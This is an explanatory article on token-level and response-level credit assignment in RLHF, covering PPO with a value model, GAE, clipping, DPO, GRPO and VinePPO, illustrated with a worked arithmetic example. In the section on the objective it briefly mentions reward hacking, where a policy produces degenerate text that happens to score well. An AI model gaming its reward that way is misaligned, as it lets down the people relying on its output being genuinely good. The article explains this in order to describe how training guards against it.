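# Token-level and instance-level credit assignment in RLHF and direct preference optimisation

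## Responses, rewards and the credit assignment problem

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a large body of text, then train it further so that its responses are useful or correct. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare whole responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices by scoring responses, and the language model learns to write responses that score highly. When a computer can check the result, as in mathematics or programming, a right-or-wrong score can replace the human comparison.

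Either way, the finished response usually receives a single judgement. The training algorithm can only raise or lower the probabilities of individual tokens, so it has to turn that judgement into many small adjustments. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a response to a grade-school maths problem at about 500 tokens, and the average response of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on the competition exam AIME 2025 at about 23,000.

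Credit assignment means deciding how much each token or step contributed to the outcome. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, trace the name to a 1961 paper by Minsky and attribute the difficulty to the long delay between an action and its effect on the reward. They trained simulated robots to run and to stand up from the floor, but most of the mathematics applies unchanged to text.

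### Generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each, a rule for which state comes next, and a reward. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) applies this to language models in the standard way. The state $s_t$ is the prompt $x$ plus all the tokens written so far. The action $a_t$ is the next token, chosen from a fixed vocabulary. The transition appends that token to the text, so the current state and the token determine the next state. The reward is zero for every token until the model stops, and then the complete response $y$ receives a single number, $R(x,y)$.

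The policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is the language model in training, seen as a rule that gives probabilities for the next token; $\theta$ stands for its weights. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

This identity lets a score for the whole response act on individual tokens, because any method that tries to raise or lower the left-hand side also acts on every term on the right.

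Textbook reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards by a factor below 1, but RLHF almost never does. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward reflects the quality of the whole response, so giving early tokens less credit merely because they came early would be arbitrary.

### The objective and the reward

Training aims for a high expected reward without letting the policy drift too far from where it began:

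$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model, usually from just before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses sampled from the policy $\pi_\theta$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty becomes very large when the policy gives high probability to text that the reference policy would almost never produce. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) explains the penalty as protection against reward hacking, where the policy produces degenerate text that happens to score well.

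The log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, so the KL penalty can also be split by token. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), applied it at each token. "Reward only at the end" therefore describes the judgement of quality, but not a KL penalty applied in this way. According to Lambert, many training runs for reasoning omit the penalty.

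The reward itself has two common sources. One is a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to give a complete response a score $r(x,y)$. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the response $y_w$ to the response $y_l$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

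If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points raises that chance to about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. In OpenAI's procedure, as Wang and colleagues describe it, labellers typically ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. Each ranking was then split into all its possible pairs, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons.

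*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) also gives a token-level version of the formula, in which each response's score is the sum of the rewards for its tokens. A comparison constrains only the two totals, so the same label fits equally well whether the better response scored higher because of its first line or its last.

The other source is an outcome reward, a single score given at the end, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. It doesn't require a model of human preferences but, like the first source, it doesn't identify which tokens mattered.

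### A worked example

In a small word problem, Ana buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each, pays with a 20-dollar note and splits the change equally with her brother. How much does each of them get? The correct answer is 4 dollars. If the policy responds in three steps, "4 × 3 = 12", "20 − 12 = 6" and "6 / 2 = 3", its final answer is wrong and the outcome reward is 0.

Suppose we also knew, at each point, how likely the policy was to finish with the correct answer. The figures below are invented for illustration.

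| Point in the response | Chance of a correct final answer | Advantage of the step just written |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | – |
| After "4 × 3 = 12" | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| After "20 − 12 = 6" | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| After "6 / 2 = 3" (end of response) | 0 | −0.1 |

The middle column is the value. Formally, $V(s_t)$ is the reward that the policy can expect if it carries on from state $s_t$, and with a reward of 1 or 0 that is the chance of being right. The action value $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward it can expect after writing the particular token $a_t$ in that state and then carrying on. The advantage is the difference:

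$$A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$$

The advantage measures how much better a token is than the policy's average choice at that point. In text generation, the current state and the chosen token determine the next state, and there is no reward before the end (leaving aside the KL penalty). $Q(s_t,a_t)$ therefore equals $V(s_{t+1})$, and the advantage is the change in value from one state to the next. At the last token, $Q$ is the reward. The advantage of a step made up of several tokens is the sum of their advantages, which equals the value after the step minus the value before it because the values in between cancel.

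The same cancellation works across the whole response. The three step advantages add up to −0.6, which is the reward of 0 minus the starting value of 0.6. Schulman and colleagues obtain this telescoping sum for the general case. A response's true step advantages therefore sum to exactly the difference between the reward received and the reward expected at the start.

The last step, "6 / 2 = 3", is correct arithmetic, but its advantage is negative because advantage measures how a step changes the expected reward. After the bad subtraction, there was still a one in ten chance that the policy would correct the mistake, and the final step removed that chance.

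The figure of −0.6 also depends on the policy. A stronger model might recover from "20 − 12 = 6" half the time, and the same step would then reduce its expected reward by less. The figure also depends on the comparison. It compares the bad subtraction with the average of everything the policy might have written there, including bad subtractions. The loss would be larger if the comparison were with the correct "20 − 12 = 8" alone. Zhang makes the general point that changing the alternative action, or the policy that writes the continuation, changes the quantity called credit.

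A response with one decisive step among several minor ones seems realistic. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the chance of a correct answer at successive steps of responses to competition problems from the MATH dataset, and found that most steps hardly changed it. In their example response, only one step matters, and it is a good one, because the model always reaches the right answer after it.

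In real training, the values in the middle column of the table are unknown, so PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the classic online method, trains a value model to estimate them. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes this model as predicting the expected value of incomplete responses under the current policy.

### The policy gradient

How an advantage becomes a change in the weights takes only a few lines to derive. Leave the KL penalty aside and write the objective for one prompt as a sum over all possible responses, each with its probability times its reward. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The sum then turns back into an average over sampled responses, and the logarithm splits into tokens:

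$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Each gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. Its coefficient sets how far to move them, and a negative coefficient reverses the direction. In this first version, every token in the response has the same coefficient.

Two further facts lead to the advantage. Averaged over all the ways the response could continue after token $a_t$, the reward is by definition $Q(s_t,a_t)$. And subtracting any quantity that depends only on the state, a baseline, leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to 1, so pushing on all of them by the same amount cancels out on average. With $V(s_t)$ as the baseline, the result is

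$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The two formulas have the same expected value, so an online method that gives every token the same credit is correct on average but noisy.

The pens show how noisy. Suppose training uses the final reward minus the starting value of 0.6 as the coefficient for every token. The wrong response then puts −0.6 on all its tokens, including those of the sound first step. But seven in ten continuations of "4 × 3 = 12" end correctly, and in those the first step receives +0.4. Its average coefficient is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = +0.1, exactly its true advantage. Single responses scatter around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.46, more than four times the signal. (For the bad second step the average coefficient is −0.5 where the advantage is −0.6. The offset is the same for every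 possible second step from that point, so it cancels.)

Schulman and colleagues observe that this noise grows with the length of the sequence, because the effect of each action gets mixed up with the effects of the actions before and after it. Using the true advantage brings the variance close to the lowest possible, but if the advantage is estimated from wrong value predictions, the gradient can point the wrong way on average. They consider this bias worse than noise, because more samples reduce only the noise. Their method, generalised advantage estimation (GAE), mixes value predictions with observed rewards to trade bias against noise.

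Whether token-level credit is worth using in online training is an empirical question. It is if the value estimates are accurate enough that the noise they remove outweighs the bias they add.

### Feedback, credit and data

These methods involve three separate choices: what the feedback judges, how finely the algorithm assigns credit, and where the responses come from. Discussions of the methods often conflate these choices.

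Feedback can cover a whole response or a smaller unit. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists preference labels on tokens, steps, sentences and conversation turns. A token's credit is the coefficient on its gradient, which may vary within a response or stay constant. Responses may be sampled from the current policy (online training) or taken from a dataset collected beforehand (offline training). This distinction is slightly less strict in practice because, as Lambert notes, most online methods reuse a batch for several updates, and the policy moves slightly away from the one that generated the batch.

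Wang and colleagues keep credit and data apart with a single formula for the gradient of any post-training method. Leaving out a division by response length, it reads

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_t GC(x,y,t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of the responses and $GC$ is the "gradient coefficient". Rejection-sampling fine-tuning makes a clean example. It samples responses, keeps the correct ones and trains on those, so the coefficient is 1 on every token of a correct response and 0 on every token of a wrong one. Its online version has the same coefficient and differs only in drawing the responses from the current policy. Wang and colleagues report that the online version goes on improving late in training, after the policy has moved well away from the model it began as. Credit has no part in that difference.

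The main methods combine the three choices in different ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores each response relative to other responses to the same prompt. VinePPO estimates values by sampling new continuations from points within a response.

| Method | Feedback covers | Credit varies by | Responses |
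|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a value model | Whole response | Token | Online |
| VinePPO | Final answer | Step | Online |
| GRPO, usual form | Whole response | Response only | Online |
| DPO | Pair of whole responses | Response only | Fixed dataset |

PPO and DPO differ in all three of these columns. If PPO beats DPO on some benchmark, finer credit assignment or fresh data may be the reason. Comparing PPO with GRPO comes closer to isolating the effect of credit assignment because both use online responses, although they also differ in other details, such as where the KL penalty enters.

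Process reward models, which score each reasoning step, can be classed as either feedback or credit assignment. Zhang counts them as credit assignment, while Kazemnejad and colleagues distinguish them from their own method, VinePPO, which optimises a given reward rather than designing a new one. The classification depends largely on where the step scores come from. If people grade the steps, their grades add new information. Math-Shepherd, an automatic method that Zhang describes, samples several continuations from each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. This is a form of credit assignment, because it distributes the result of the final-answer check over the steps.

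Inconsistent vocabulary adds to the confusion. "Instance-level", "sequence-level", "response-level" and "bandit" credit all mean that every token of a response shares one coefficient. For the same idea, Zhang prefers "episode-level", *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses "trajectory-wise", and *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) uses "sentence-wise", which it contrasts with "token-wise". In Lambert's example of this shared credit, two responses score 3 and 1. Their mean is 2, so every token of the better response gets +1 and every token of the worse one gets −1.

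In a bandit problem, the learner makes one choice and receives one reward, and the episode ends. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that this may suit language models better than the token-by-token view, because the reward arrives only once the sequence is complete. But "bandit" can also describe how feedback arrives rather than how credit is assigned. The InstructGPT paper calls its training environment a bandit environment because the model gives one response to a prompt and receives one score, which ends the episode. Yet its training method, PPO with a value function, assigns credit token by token. Rafailov and colleagues call this arrangement, common to most classical RLHF, "an interesting contradiction".

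## How PPO with a value model assigns credit to each token

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. The method alternates between collecting a batch of data with the current policy and making several passes of updates over that batch. For a language model, one round goes like this:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
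2. The reward model, or an automatic checker, scores each finished response.
3. The training code subtracts a KL penalty at each token.
4. The value model predicts, at every token, how much reward is still to come.
5. GAE turns the rewards and predictions into an advantage for each token.
6. A clipped objective updates the policy.
7. A squared-error loss updates the value model.

Kazemnejad and colleagues used 64 prompts per round in their maths experiments, with 8 responses to each, for a total of 512 responses of up to 1,024 tokens each.

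### The reward at each token

Write $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the policy that produced the batch, and number the tokens of a response from 0 to $T-1$. The reward for token $t$ is then

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta\left[\log \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\right] & \text{if } t < T-1 \\[4pt] R(x,y) - \beta\left[\log \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\right] & \text{if } t = T-1 \end{cases}$$

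The bracket estimates the KL divergence at that position from the single token sampled from the policy. If the token's probability was 50% under the policy and 25% under the reference policy, the bracket is $\log 2$, about 0.69, and with $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty is 0.035. A token that is less likely under the policy than under the reference policy gets a small bonus instead, but the expected penalty over all tokens the policy might sample is never negative. If training starts from the reference policy, the two models are identical at first, so the penalty is initially zero for every token.

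Of the two terms in the bracket, Rafailov and colleagues include only the reference policy's, $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, in the reward. The policy's own term appears in their objective as a separate entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many tokens. The overall objective is the same.

The KL penalty is applied to the token that diverges from the reference policy, but it also counts against earlier tokens, because a token's advantage includes all the reward that follows it. A token can therefore lose credit for leading to text that is unlikely under the reference policy, even if the token itself is likely. Kazemnejad and colleagues instead add the penalty directly to the loss, as some newer implementations do, so that it affects the token probabilities without changing the advantages.

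The last token is normally the marker that ends the response, but developers also cap the length, so some responses stop mid-sentence. Lambert warns that reward models score truncated text unpredictably, and recommends giving those responses a fixed penalty instead. This may matter less when an automatic checker determines the reward. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried a reward of −1 for truncated solutions and saw no improvement, so they gave the usual reward for correctness at the last token before the cut.

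### Predicting a value at every token

The value model $V_\phi$ has its own weights $\phi$ and is usually another language model. Developers start from a copy of the reference policy or the reward model and replace the layer that outputs next-token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. One pass over a finished response gives a prediction at every position. When the KL penalty is part of the reward, the value model learns to predict the return with the penalties subtracted.

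The value model can be initialised from a reward model, which already turns text into a number. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that doing so biases its values, because a reward model learns to score only finished responses and tends to give unfinished text a lower score.

The value model adds substantially to PPO's memory use and computation. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory for a 7-billion-parameter value model and its optimiser at 112 GB, which works out at 16 bytes per parameter, and say that it doubles PPO's use of GPU memory. The value model also needs one forward pass to make its predictions, then forward and backward passes to train on them. A full RLHF setup has four models, with the policy and the value model in training and the reference policy and the reward model frozen. GRPO and similar methods drop the value model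 partly to save memory and computation.

### From predictions to advantages

The basic ingredient of the advantage is the temporal difference, also known as the TD error or TD residual:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The discount $\gamma$ is 1 here, and the value after the last token is zero. The temporal difference is the reward for the token plus the change in the value model's prediction. If the predictions are exact, this difference equals the token's true advantage.

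With a learned value model the predictions are not exact, so it may be safer to rely on more of what actually happened. An estimate that looks $k$ tokens ahead adds up $k$ temporal differences. The intermediate predictions cancel, leaving

$$\hat{A}_t^{(k)} = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+k-1} + V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

A small $k$ relies mostly on the prediction $V(s_{t+k})$, and a large $k$ mostly on observed rewards. GAE avoids choosing one $k$ by averaging all of these estimates, with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$ that shrink as $k$ grows. Schulman and colleagues show that the average reduces to a simple sum:

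$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-1-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Code computes this in a single loop backwards from the last token, applying $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}$ at each step. At $\lambda = 0$, $\hat{A}_t$ is just the token's own temporal difference, $\delta_t$. At $\lambda = 1$, it equals $G_t - V(s_t)$, where $G_t$ is the return, the total reward received from token $t$ onwards.

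The same paper also interprets the formula as reward shaping. Adding the change in the value model's estimate to each token's reward turns one late reward into a reward at every token, and changes the total over the response only by the constant $-V(s_0)$. GAE with $\gamma = 1$ then discounts these new rewards by $\lambda$, which sets how strongly later rewards count towards each token's advantage.

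Setting the discount $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks late rewards, which biases the gradient even if the value model is perfect. Setting $\lambda$ below 1 adds bias only if the value model is wrong.

### The pens at three settings of lambda

The true values along the failed pens response were 0.6, 0.7, 0.1 and 0. If we treat each step as a single action, leave out the KL penalty and assume that the value model predicts these values exactly, the temporal differences are +0.1, −0.6 and −0.1.

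At $\lambda = 0.95$, the calculation works backwards from the last step, whose advantage is still −0.1. The subtraction step's advantage is −0.6 + 0.95 × (−0.1) = −0.695, and the multiplication step's is 0.1 + 0.95 × (−0.695), or about −0.56.

| Setting | "4 × 3 = 12" | "20 − 12 = 6" | "6 / 2 = 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| $\lambda = 0.95$ | −0.56 | −0.695 | −0.1 |
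| $\lambda = 1$ | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 |

Only $\lambda = 0$ penalises the incorrect subtraction alone. At the other two settings, the update also lowers the probability of the correct multiplication, almost as strongly as that of the mistake, even though every value is exact. This happens because the sum for the first step includes the temporal differences of the later steps, and in this response those steps include the mistake.

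The first step's credit is positive only on average. Suppose that after "4 × 3 = 12" the policy subtracts correctly three times in four, and that the chance of success is 0.9 after a correct subtraction and 0.1 after an incorrect one. (This agrees with the value of 0.7, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.) The temporal difference of the subtraction is then +0.2 three times in four and −0.6 one time in four, which averages zero. The last step's temporal difference also averages zero, as happens whenever values are exact, because a state's value is already the average over everything that can follow. Later temporal differences therefore add noise to the first step's credit without changing its expected value, which is +0.1 at every $\lambda$. The standard deviation of this credit across continuations is 0 at $\lambda = 0$, about 0.43 at $\lambda = 0.95$, and 0.46 at $\lambda = 1$, the same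 as when every token shares one coefficient.

In practice, PPO applies $\lambda$ once per token rather than once per step, so distance matters more than the table suggests. If the mistake came 20 tokens after the multiplication, the multiplication's advantage would include about 36% of the mistake's temporal difference at $\lambda = 0.95$, and all of it at $\lambda = 1$.

### Bias and variance

The argument for setting $\lambda$ above 0 is that the value model makes errors. If its values were exact, $\lambda = 0$ would be the obvious choice. Suppose the model still predicts 0.7 after the bad subtraction. The temporal differences become +0.1, 0 and −0.7, and the advantages change as follows.

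| Setting | "4 × 3 = 12" | "20 − 12 = 6" | "6 / 2 = 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | +0.1 | 0 | −0.7 |
| $\lambda = 0.95$ | −0.53 | −0.665 | −0.7 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

At $\lambda = 0$ the mistaken subtraction now gets no penalty in any sample, and the correct division is penalised instead. At $\lambda = 1$ the subtraction still gets −0.7, since its advantage uses only the observed reward and the value predicted before the step. The division's coefficient changes from −0.1 to −0.7, but here the wrong prediction serves only as a baseline, so it adds noise and no bias.

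With $\lambda = 1$, the gradient is correct on average however bad the value model is, but it includes all the randomness from sampling the rest of the response. Lowering $\lambda$ removes some of that randomness by relying more on the value model's predictions.

A common default for language models is $\lambda = 0.95$. Yuan and colleagues trace this value to robot simulations and Atari games, where rewards build up along the way and make the return very noisy. They question whether it suits tasks with a single, well-defined score at the end, particularly when responses are long. At $\lambda = 0.95$, only about 0.6% of the final reward directly reaches a token 100 places earlier. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried values from 0.95 to 1 on their maths tasks and found that 1 worked best.

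With a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty in the reward, the advantage at $\lambda = 1$ is $1 - V(s_t)$ for every token of a correct response and $-V(s_t)$ for every token of a wrong one. If the value predictions stay between 0 and 1, advantages are never negative in a correct response or positive in a wrong one. PPO at this setting therefore gives tokens different coefficients but doesn't separate the good tokens in a failed response from the bad ones. Unlike response-level credit, it uses a baseline that changes during the response, so tokens in a failed response get advantages close to zero while the predicted chance of success is low.

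Many implementations then normalise the advantages across the batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lambert describes this as optional but stabilising. It keeps the advantages in the same order, but subtracting the batch mean can flip the sign of a small one.

### The clipped update

Generating text is slow, so PPO can reuse each batch for several gradient steps. It corrects for the policy's drift between steps with the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each token,

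$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

and maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Code usually minimises the negative of this expression as a loss. The advantages stay fixed during the policy update, so the gradient of this loss does not pass into the value model.

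At the first gradient step every ratio is 1, so the update is the ordinary policy gradient with $\hat{A}_t$ as the coefficient. After that, the coefficient on a token's gradient is $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$, or zero when clipping takes effect.

The bad subtraction has an advantage of −0.695 at $\lambda = 0.95$, so the updates lower its probability. If the policy originally gave it a probability of 0.25 (again counting the whole step as one action), the ratio drops below 0.8 once the probability falls below 0.20. The clipped term is then the smaller of the two and doesn't change with $\theta$, so the step has no further effect on the weights during this round.

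Taking the minimum means that clipping stops an update only when the probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction. A probability can also move the wrong way, because all tokens share the same weights. If updates for other responses had raised the probability of the bad subtraction to 0.325, its ratio would be 1.3. The unclipped product would be about −0.90 and the clipped one about −0.83. The minimum is the unclipped product, which depends on $\theta$, so the gradient would continue to push the probability down.

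Limiting the update made a large difference in the original PPO experiments. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, and the best KL-based alternative averaged 0.74. Without clipping or a KL penalty, the average was −0.39, because training left the policy much worse than random on one task.

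Those policies were small networks trained from scratch, and the result may not carry over to a pretrained language model. Lambert points out that many language-model runs take only one gradient step per batch, in which case the ratio is always 1 and clipping never applies. Training for the open Tülu 3 models used four update iterations per batch at 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only one at 405 billion, to keep training stable. Kazemnejad and colleagues went over each batch of 512 responses twice in minibatches of 64, or 16 gradient steps per batch.

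When clipping applies, it alters the credit that GAE assigned, because it works on each token separately. A ratio of 1.2 lets a token with a probability of 0.5 rise to 0.6, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient disappears. Even a large, accurate advantage therefore has a limited effect on a rare token within one round. Lambert notes that this can hold back rare but important tokens, such as those in a key reasoning step that the policy seldom writes.

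### Fitting the value model

The same batch trains the value model. In its plain form the loss is the squared difference between each prediction and the return that followed:

$$L_V(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{1}{2}\left(V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\right)^2\right]$$

Many implementations also clip the value model's predictions when computing its loss. They calculate a second error with the new prediction limited to a range around the old one, within 0.2 in the experiments of Kazemnejad and colleagues, and use the larger of the two errors. In the original PPO paper, the policy and the value function could also share one network trained on a single objective, but for language models they are typically separate.

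In the failed pens response, the return is 0 from every point, so the loss pulls all the predictions towards 0, including the one after the correct multiplication. Other responses with the same first step end correctly and pull that prediction towards 1. The average squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the mean outcome, which is 0.7. The value model can therefore learn that a first step was sound without anyone labelling it.

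A value model is rarely trained on the same partial response many times, because responses to the same prompt may diverge within a few words. It therefore has to estimate the value of each new partial response from similar ones in its training data. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that these estimates are often wrong on maths problems.

When GAE also supplies the targets, the value model trains towards $\hat{A}_t + V(s_t)$ instead, using the predictions made before the update. At $\lambda = 1$ this is again the observed return. At $\lambda = 0$, with exact values, the targets for the three states in the pens response are 0.7, 0.1 and 0. The first two are the predictions for the next state, and only the last comes from the actual reward. An error in one state's prediction therefore carries into the target for the state before it. Partly for this reason, Yuan and colleagues prefer $\lambda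 = 1$ for fitting the value model, but they allow a lower $\lambda$ for the policy.

### A reward for whole responses, optimised token by token

In standard RLHF, a reward for whole responses is mathematically compatible with an optimiser that works on single tokens, although Rafailov and colleagues saw a contradiction between the two. A reward that arrives at the last token is valid in a token-by-token decision process, and the value of every partial response follows from it.

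But the mismatch does affect what token-level credit means in PPO. Apart from the KL penalty, the differences in credit between the tokens of one response come from the value model's predictions of the final score, not from the labellers. A token earns credit if it raises the expected score under the policy, whether or not a labeller would have liked it. If the reward model overrates long answers, an accurate value model will credit the tokens that make an answer longer.

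Scoring unfinished text with the reward model would not give the text's value. A reward model may score the first half of a sound solution poorly because it contains no answer, but the text's value is high if the policy usually finishes such solutions correctly. Values also change as the policy learns, so PPO has to keep training the value model throughout the run.

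## How accurate learned value models are on reasoning

Suppose the value model in the pens example predicts 0.65 after the bad subtraction instead of 0.1. At $\lambda = 0$, the subtraction then gets an advantage of only −0.05, and the harmless division after it gets −0.65.

At $\lambda = 0$, overestimating the value after a step raises that step's credit and lowers the next step's by the same amount. An underestimate does the reverse. If all the predictions for a response are too high by the same amount, the errors cancel at every token except the last. Credit at a low $\lambda$ therefore depends mostly on whether the value model predicts changes in value accurately.

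Raising $\lambda$ reduces the influence of one wrong prediction on the tokens before it. But errors probably last for many tokens, since a value model that misses a mistake at first may well keep missing it. If the predictions stay too high by a constant amount for $n$ tokens after the mistake, the mistake's advantage estimate includes a fraction $1-\lambda^n$ of that error. At $\lambda = 0.95$, this fraction is 64% for 20 tokens and 99% for 100.

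### Predictions against sampled outcomes

Kazemnejad and colleagues measured these errors on two maths datasets, MATH and the easier, grade-school GSM8K. They used two open models pretrained on mathematical text, DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B. They fine-tuned each model on the dataset's worked solutions, then trained it using PPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

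To estimate the true value after a reasoning step, the researchers gave the policy the problem and the partial response, sampled 256 continuations and took the fraction that ended correctly. This Monte Carlo value estimate has a standard error of at most about 0.03, so it is a reasonable reference.

A prediction counted as correct if it came within 0.05 of the reference. For DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, the value model's accuracy started low and rose to 65% during training. The value model often gave high values to states from which the policy almost never succeeded, and low values to states from which the policy nearly always succeeded.

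The value model did worse on a ranking test. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same partial response and checked whether the model predicted the highest value for the step with the highest reference value. Random guessing would find the best step 20% of the time, and the value model stayed near that level for most of training, improving slightly later. Some of these choices were presumably close to ties, because most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success. However, estimates from fresh continuations picked the best step with high accuracy on the same test, so the steps did differ in value.

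The value model's error also grew as the response went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the value model can rely on memorisation, whereas later steps are more varied and require it to generalise. If so, the problem should be worse in longer responses.

### Good fit, poor ranking

Undertraining would be a simple explanation for these failures, but the usual check doesn't support it. Explained variance measures how much of the variation in the true values $v_i$ the predictions $\hat v_i$ capture:

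$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (v_i - \hat v_i)^2}{\sum_i (v_i - \bar v)^2}$$

A perfect value model scores 1, and one that always predicts the overall mean $\bar v$ scores 0. The value models in this study scored between 0.7 and 0.9, which Kazemnejad and colleagues take as a sign of good training.

A value model can have high explained variance and still rank steps poorly, because problems differ so much in difficulty. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with an average chance of success of 0.8, and half are hard, with an average of 0.2. The next step then raises or lowers the true value by 0.15, equally often. A value model that predicts only these averages gives good and bad steps on the same problem the same score. The variance between problems is 0.09 and the variance between steps is 0.0225, so the model's explained variance is still 0.09 / 0.1125, or 0.80.

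With this value model and $\lambda = 1$, PPO would give every token of a response to an easy problem the same coefficient, the reward minus 0.8. This is response-level credit, but it requires training a second large network. GRPO and RLOO, which have no value model, get a similar baseline by averaging the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. The real value models' predictions did vary within a response, but the ranking test suggests that much of this variation was uninformative.

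### Replacing the value model with continuations

In VinePPO, Kazemnejad and colleagues use Monte Carlo estimates during training as well. The method splits each response into steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation. From the end of each step the current policy writes $K$ fresh continuations $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$, and their average reward becomes the value estimate:

$$\hat V_{\text{MC}}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k)$$

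The advantage of a step is the value estimate after it minus the value estimate before it, and every token in the step receives that advantage. The continuations serve only to estimate values. The policy update uses the original responses, as in PPO.

These estimates are right on average for any $K$, even 1, but they are noisy. The default is $K = 9$. In the pens example, nine continuations at each point would give the bad subtraction an advantage of −0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.18, which is a clear signal. The sound multiplication would get +0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.22, which is larger than the advantage itself but about half what it would be if every token got the same coefficient.

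On the 0.05 test, VinePPO's estimates were correct 70% to 90% of the time throughout training, partly because the states were easy to judge. Nine continuations can give only ten different averages, and none is within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5. The score could be this high only if most states led to almost certain success or failure, where nine samples are enough.

The resulting credit often looks sensible. One problem gives $f(x) = 2x-3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5-4x$ and asks for $g(4)$. The policy starts to calculate $f(4)$ when it should find the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$. That step has an advantage of −0.6, and every later step has an advantage of zero because the response can no longer succeed. But in another example, two routine steps in adding fractions receive −0.3 and +0.4, although Kazemnejad and colleagues see nothing meaningfully wrong or insightful in either. With nine continuations per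 point, sampling noise alone could produce differences of that size.

#### Accuracy after training

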